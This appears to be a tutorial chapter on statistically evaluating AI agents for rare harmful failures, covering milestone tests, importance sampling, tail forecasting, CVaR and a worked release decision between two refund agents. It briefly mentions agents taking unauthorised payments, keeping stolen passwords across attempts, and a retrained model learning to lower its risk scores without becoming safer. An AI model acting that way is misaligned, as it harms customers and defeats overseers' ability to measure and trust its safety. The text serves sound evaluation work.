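Even if an agent fails every single attempt at a task, that doesn't by itself limit what it could achieve in a long series of attempts. Evaluators often test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task by dividing the task into milestones, starting the agent from a prepared state before each one, and letting it try a few times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses what it means if every attempt fails.

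The answer depends on what a failure erases. Suppose a task has $k$ milestones and the agent passes each with a small probability $p$ per attempt. Its chance of finishing within $B$ attempts is approximately

$$Bp^k\ \text{ if each failure sends it back to the start,}\qquad \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!}\ \text{ if it keeps its progress.}$$

With four milestones and ten failed attempts at each, the evaluator can claim with 97.5% confidence that the chance of finishing is at most 1%. That claim covers at least 169 attempts if failures reset the task, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the agent can save files, keep stolen passwords or keep its progress in some other way.

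The calculation also requires a limit on the chance of success after every possible history, not just on average. Suppose a task has two milestones, progress is saved, and each attempt succeeds 10% of the time on average. If attempts are independent, two attempts finish the task 1% of the time. But if in 10% of campaigns the agent finds a method that always works, and in the rest it always fails, two attempts finish the task 10% of the time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that the milestone test doesn't check this assumption.

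### Failures too rare to sample

A model that answers billions of questions will show failures too rare to appear in any practical test. Kaur gives a rough limit for direct testing with at most 100,000 independent trials. If one hypothesis has half the failure rate of another, and the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, seeing no failures less than doubles the odds in favour of the lower rate.

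#### Making failures more common

One solution is to sample from an altered model that fails more often and then correct for the alteration. This is called *importance sampling*. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, shifted a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted each answer $x$ by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it:

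$$\hat P(\text{harm})=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the altered model makes each harmful answer 1,000 times as likely. Of 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 are harmful, each with a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate is $0.05/500$, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

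Their first experiment shows why such estimates are needed. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the models always chose the most likely next word. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

The method needs access to the model's internals and probabilities, and an altered model that fails in the same ways as the original. It would also be harder to use on the refund agent's 100-step runs, because the weights multiply over everything the agent writes, making the estimate noisier.

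#### Extrapolating from the largest risks

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. They measure how close each test query comes to causing a failure, then use the riskiest ones to forecast the worst query among many more. The method has four steps:

1. For each test query, measure the *elicitation probability* $p$, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. It may be one in a million, so that no failure ever appears in the test.
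2. Convert it to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries above each score, $\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$.
4. Extend the line to the share $1/n$. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is $-(\log n+b)/a$.

The straight line means that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the exponent of the riskiest query's probability shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have an exponent of about 2.7, or a probability of 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 an exponent of about 1.8, or a probability of 1.7%.

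Extreme value theory, the statistics of largest and smallest values, gives a reason to expect a straight line for many distributions. But extrapolating from that line works only if it stays straight far beyond the data and the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were that close. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the data. They did not test forecasts across more than about three orders of magnitude or study attackers who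 adapt.

In a later test, however, the forecasts were too low for all eleven models. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, forecast the chance that a model's reply to a real user prompt marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word.

The line can underestimate the risk for two reasons. The tail may curve, so that risks grow faster than the line, or real use may include a rare kind of query that is missing from the test. Suppose one refund request in 10,000 comes from a fraudster with forged papers who deceives the agent half the time. A test of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of including no such request. In that case the line describes only ordinary customers, and no method of fitting it would account for the fraud.

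Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model until the forecast is accurate. This reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold in a game where a model had to keep a password secret. They recommend checking the retrained model with other measures, because it could learn to lower its scores without becoming safer.

*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review, describes judging how well a method extrapolates as inherently difficult. A company can therefore treat a forecast that a failure is likely at scale as a warning. A reassuring forecast is weaker evidence, because the two causes Schwarzer and Niekum identify can make a forecast too low without any sign in the test data.

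### Limits on the average and limits on bad runs

Once the evaluator can estimate a rate, the company needs a rule for deciding whether that rate is acceptable. Suppose each run has a cost $C$, and the company sets a limit of 25 on the average. One system costs 20 in every run. Another costs nothing in 80% of runs and 100 in the other 20%, so it also averages 20 and both systems pass.

A *chance constraint* limits how often a run may exceed a bound:

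$$P(C>25)\le\delta.$$

With $\delta=5\%$, the first system passes, because none of its runs exceeds 25, and the second fails, because 20% of them do.

A chance constraint doesn't count how far a run goes over the bound. A system that costs nothing in 96% of runs and 10,000 in the other 4% would pass. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, fills this gap. It is the mean cost of the worst share $\beta$ of runs:

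$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta=\frac1\beta\int_0^\beta q(u)\,du,$$

where $q(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of runs exceeds. The mean loss in the worst 1% of runs, used earlier for the steady and the erratic agent, is the CVaR for $\beta=1\%$.

| Measure | Always 20 | 0 in 80% of runs, 100 in 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 20 | 20 |
| Share of runs above 25 | 0% | 20% |
| Mean of the worst 10% of runs | 20 | 100 |
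| Mean of the worst 40% of runs | 20 | 50 |
| Mean of the worst 80% of runs | 20 | 25 |

If the mean cost of the worst 5% of runs is at most 25, no more than 5% of runs can have a cost above 25. A limit on this mean, called CVaR, is therefore stricter than a chance constraint with the same bound and percentage. But it is harder to check because it averages only the worst runs, and the worst 1% of 300 runs is three runs.

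For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a run included an unauthorised payment, the mean over runs is the share of runs in which it happened, so a limit on the mean is already a chance constraint.

Both kinds of limit appear in constrained reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible within a limit on cost. The usual version limits the expected total cost,

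$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d,$$

where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$ and $d$ is the limit. Training under this rule can produce the second system in the table if it earns more. Schwarzer and Niekum cite work that addresses this by estimating the CVaR of the total cost during training, or by limiting an extreme quantile of the cost. Limiting the 95% quantile to 25 is the same as a chance constraint with $\delta=5\%$.

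An evaluator should find out which kind of limit a developer used in training. If the developer limited only the average, the evaluator has more reason to look for rare runs far above that limit.

### Gates and weighted totals

Companies often combine several measures into one score. Suppose a company weights task success at 70% and safety, the share of runs without an unauthorised action, at 30%. An agent with 92% success and 98% safety scores 93.8, and one with 88% success and 100% safety scores 91.6. The first agent ranks higher because its extra successes make up for its violations. Raising the safety weight above two thirds would reverse this order, but a very capable agent could still make up for violations with successes. With 70% on safety, an agent that always succeeds and commits a violation in one run out of ten scores 93, while an agent that never commits one and succeeds 60%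 of the time scores 88.

A gate prevents this because an agent has to pass it whatever its other scores. Gates are right for harms that other benefits can't offset, such as paying a stranger with a customer's money. A weighted total is fine for things the company is willing to trade off, such as speed and cost. The company can use both, applying the gates first and then ranking the remaining agents by weighted total.

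A pass rule also has to allow for uncertainty. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing whether a change has made an agent worse, uses three verdicts. The agent passes if the lower end of the interval for its success rate is at or above the threshold, and fails if the upper end is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. For a violation rate, the agent passes if the upper end is at or below the threshold and fails if the lower end is above it. If a failure could cause serious harm, the company should not release an agent on an inconclusive result, because the test has not shown that the agent meets the threshold.

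### Objections to strict rules

The worst result tends to get worse as the number of runs grows. The erratic agent, which loses £50,000 in one run out of 1,000, has a 99% chance of losing nothing in ten runs and a 95% chance of at least one such loss in 3,000. Judging agents by their worst run would therefore give evaluators a reason to test less. A limit on the failure rate avoids this problem because a larger test makes a good agent more likely to pass, as the first table in this section shows.

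Strict pass rules can also reject useful systems. A rule of "no violations ever" is impossible to verify, and human staff would fail it too. The company should choose a violation rate it can tolerate and plan enough runs to give a good agent a fair chance of passing. If a useful agent fails, the company can often release it with less authority, for example by letting it prepare refunds that a clerk approves.

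Cost is the most practical objection. At £2 per simulated run, 2,995 runs cost about £6,000, which is reasonable for an agent that will do 5,000 runs a year but not for one that will do 50. The company can learn more from each run by starting it just before a risky situation. Suppose 2% of queues contain a request from someone posing as another customer. If 300 runs that all contain such a request produce no wrong payments, the upper limit on the rate of wrong payments in that situation is about 1%, which is 0.02% of all runs. Reaching the same limit with ordinary queues would take about 15,000 runs. This method tests only that one route to failure, so the company still needs ordinary runs to find others.

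### A release decision

The company must now choose between two refund agents. It expects 5,000 runs a year, and its staff can trace and correct about 50 unauthorised payments a year, or one per 100 runs. It writes the following rule before testing.

- The test consists of 300 different queues, drawn at random from last year's records, with one run per queue and the settings the company will use.
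- A program labels each run for completion and for unauthorised actions. People check every flagged run and a random sample of the others.
- An agent may be released only if the 95% upper limit on its rate of runs with an unauthorised action is below 1%. With 300 runs, this means none.
- The 95% lower limit on its completion rate must be at least 80%.
- If both agents pass, the company chooses the one that completes more queues.
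- Nobody may extend the test. An agent that misses a gate can return once, after a fix, with 300 new queues.

The last line matters because every attempt is another chance to pass by luck. An agent with a true violation rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a single 300-run test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests.

The table shows the results. Each limit is an exact one-sided 95% limit, so the two together form a 90% interval.

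| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Queues completed | 276 of 300 (92%) | 264 of 300 (88%) |
| Lower and upper limits | 88.9% and 94.4% | 84.5% and 91.0% |
| Runs with an unauthorised action | 6 of 300 (2%) | 0 of 300 (0%) |
| Lower and upper limits | 0.9% and 3.9% | 0% and 0.99% |
| Completion gate | pass | pass |
| Violation gate | inconclusive | pass |

The company releases B, although A has the better completion rate and would be chosen on the weighted total above. Over a year, the company would expect A to complete about 200 more queues than B and to take unauthorised actions in about 100 runs, with lower and upper limits of about 44 and 195. B's upper limit is 50 runs with unauthorised actions.

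A's result is inconclusive because an agent with a true violation rate of 1% would have six or more runs with violations in 300 about 8% of the time. More runs would hardly help, because A would need about 1,180 in total without a seventh violation to bring the upper limit below 1%. That is practically impossible if its true rate is near 2%.

The difference in completion rates is less certain than the difference in violations. If the results are independent, the 95% interval for A's advantage in completion rate is about −1 to +9 percentage points. If the two agents were equally likely to commit violations, a split as uneven as six to none would happen about 3% of the time.

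B only just passed, because a single violation would have raised its upper limit to 1.6%. The company therefore has a clerk approve every payment in the first 1,000 live runs and records each unauthorised payment that B attempts. If there are none, and live queues resemble the test queues, B will have 1,300 clean runs and its upper limit will fall to about 0.23%. The test and live runs can be combined only if nothing changes in the meantime. Pan and colleagues point out that evidence applies to the exact configuration tested, so the company would need to retest whatever a new model, prompt or tool affects.

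Agent A may still be worth repairing. If all six violations came from skipping the identity check after a customer complained, the company could add a program that blocks payments to unverified customers. It would then test the repaired agent on the 300 new queues that its rule requires.
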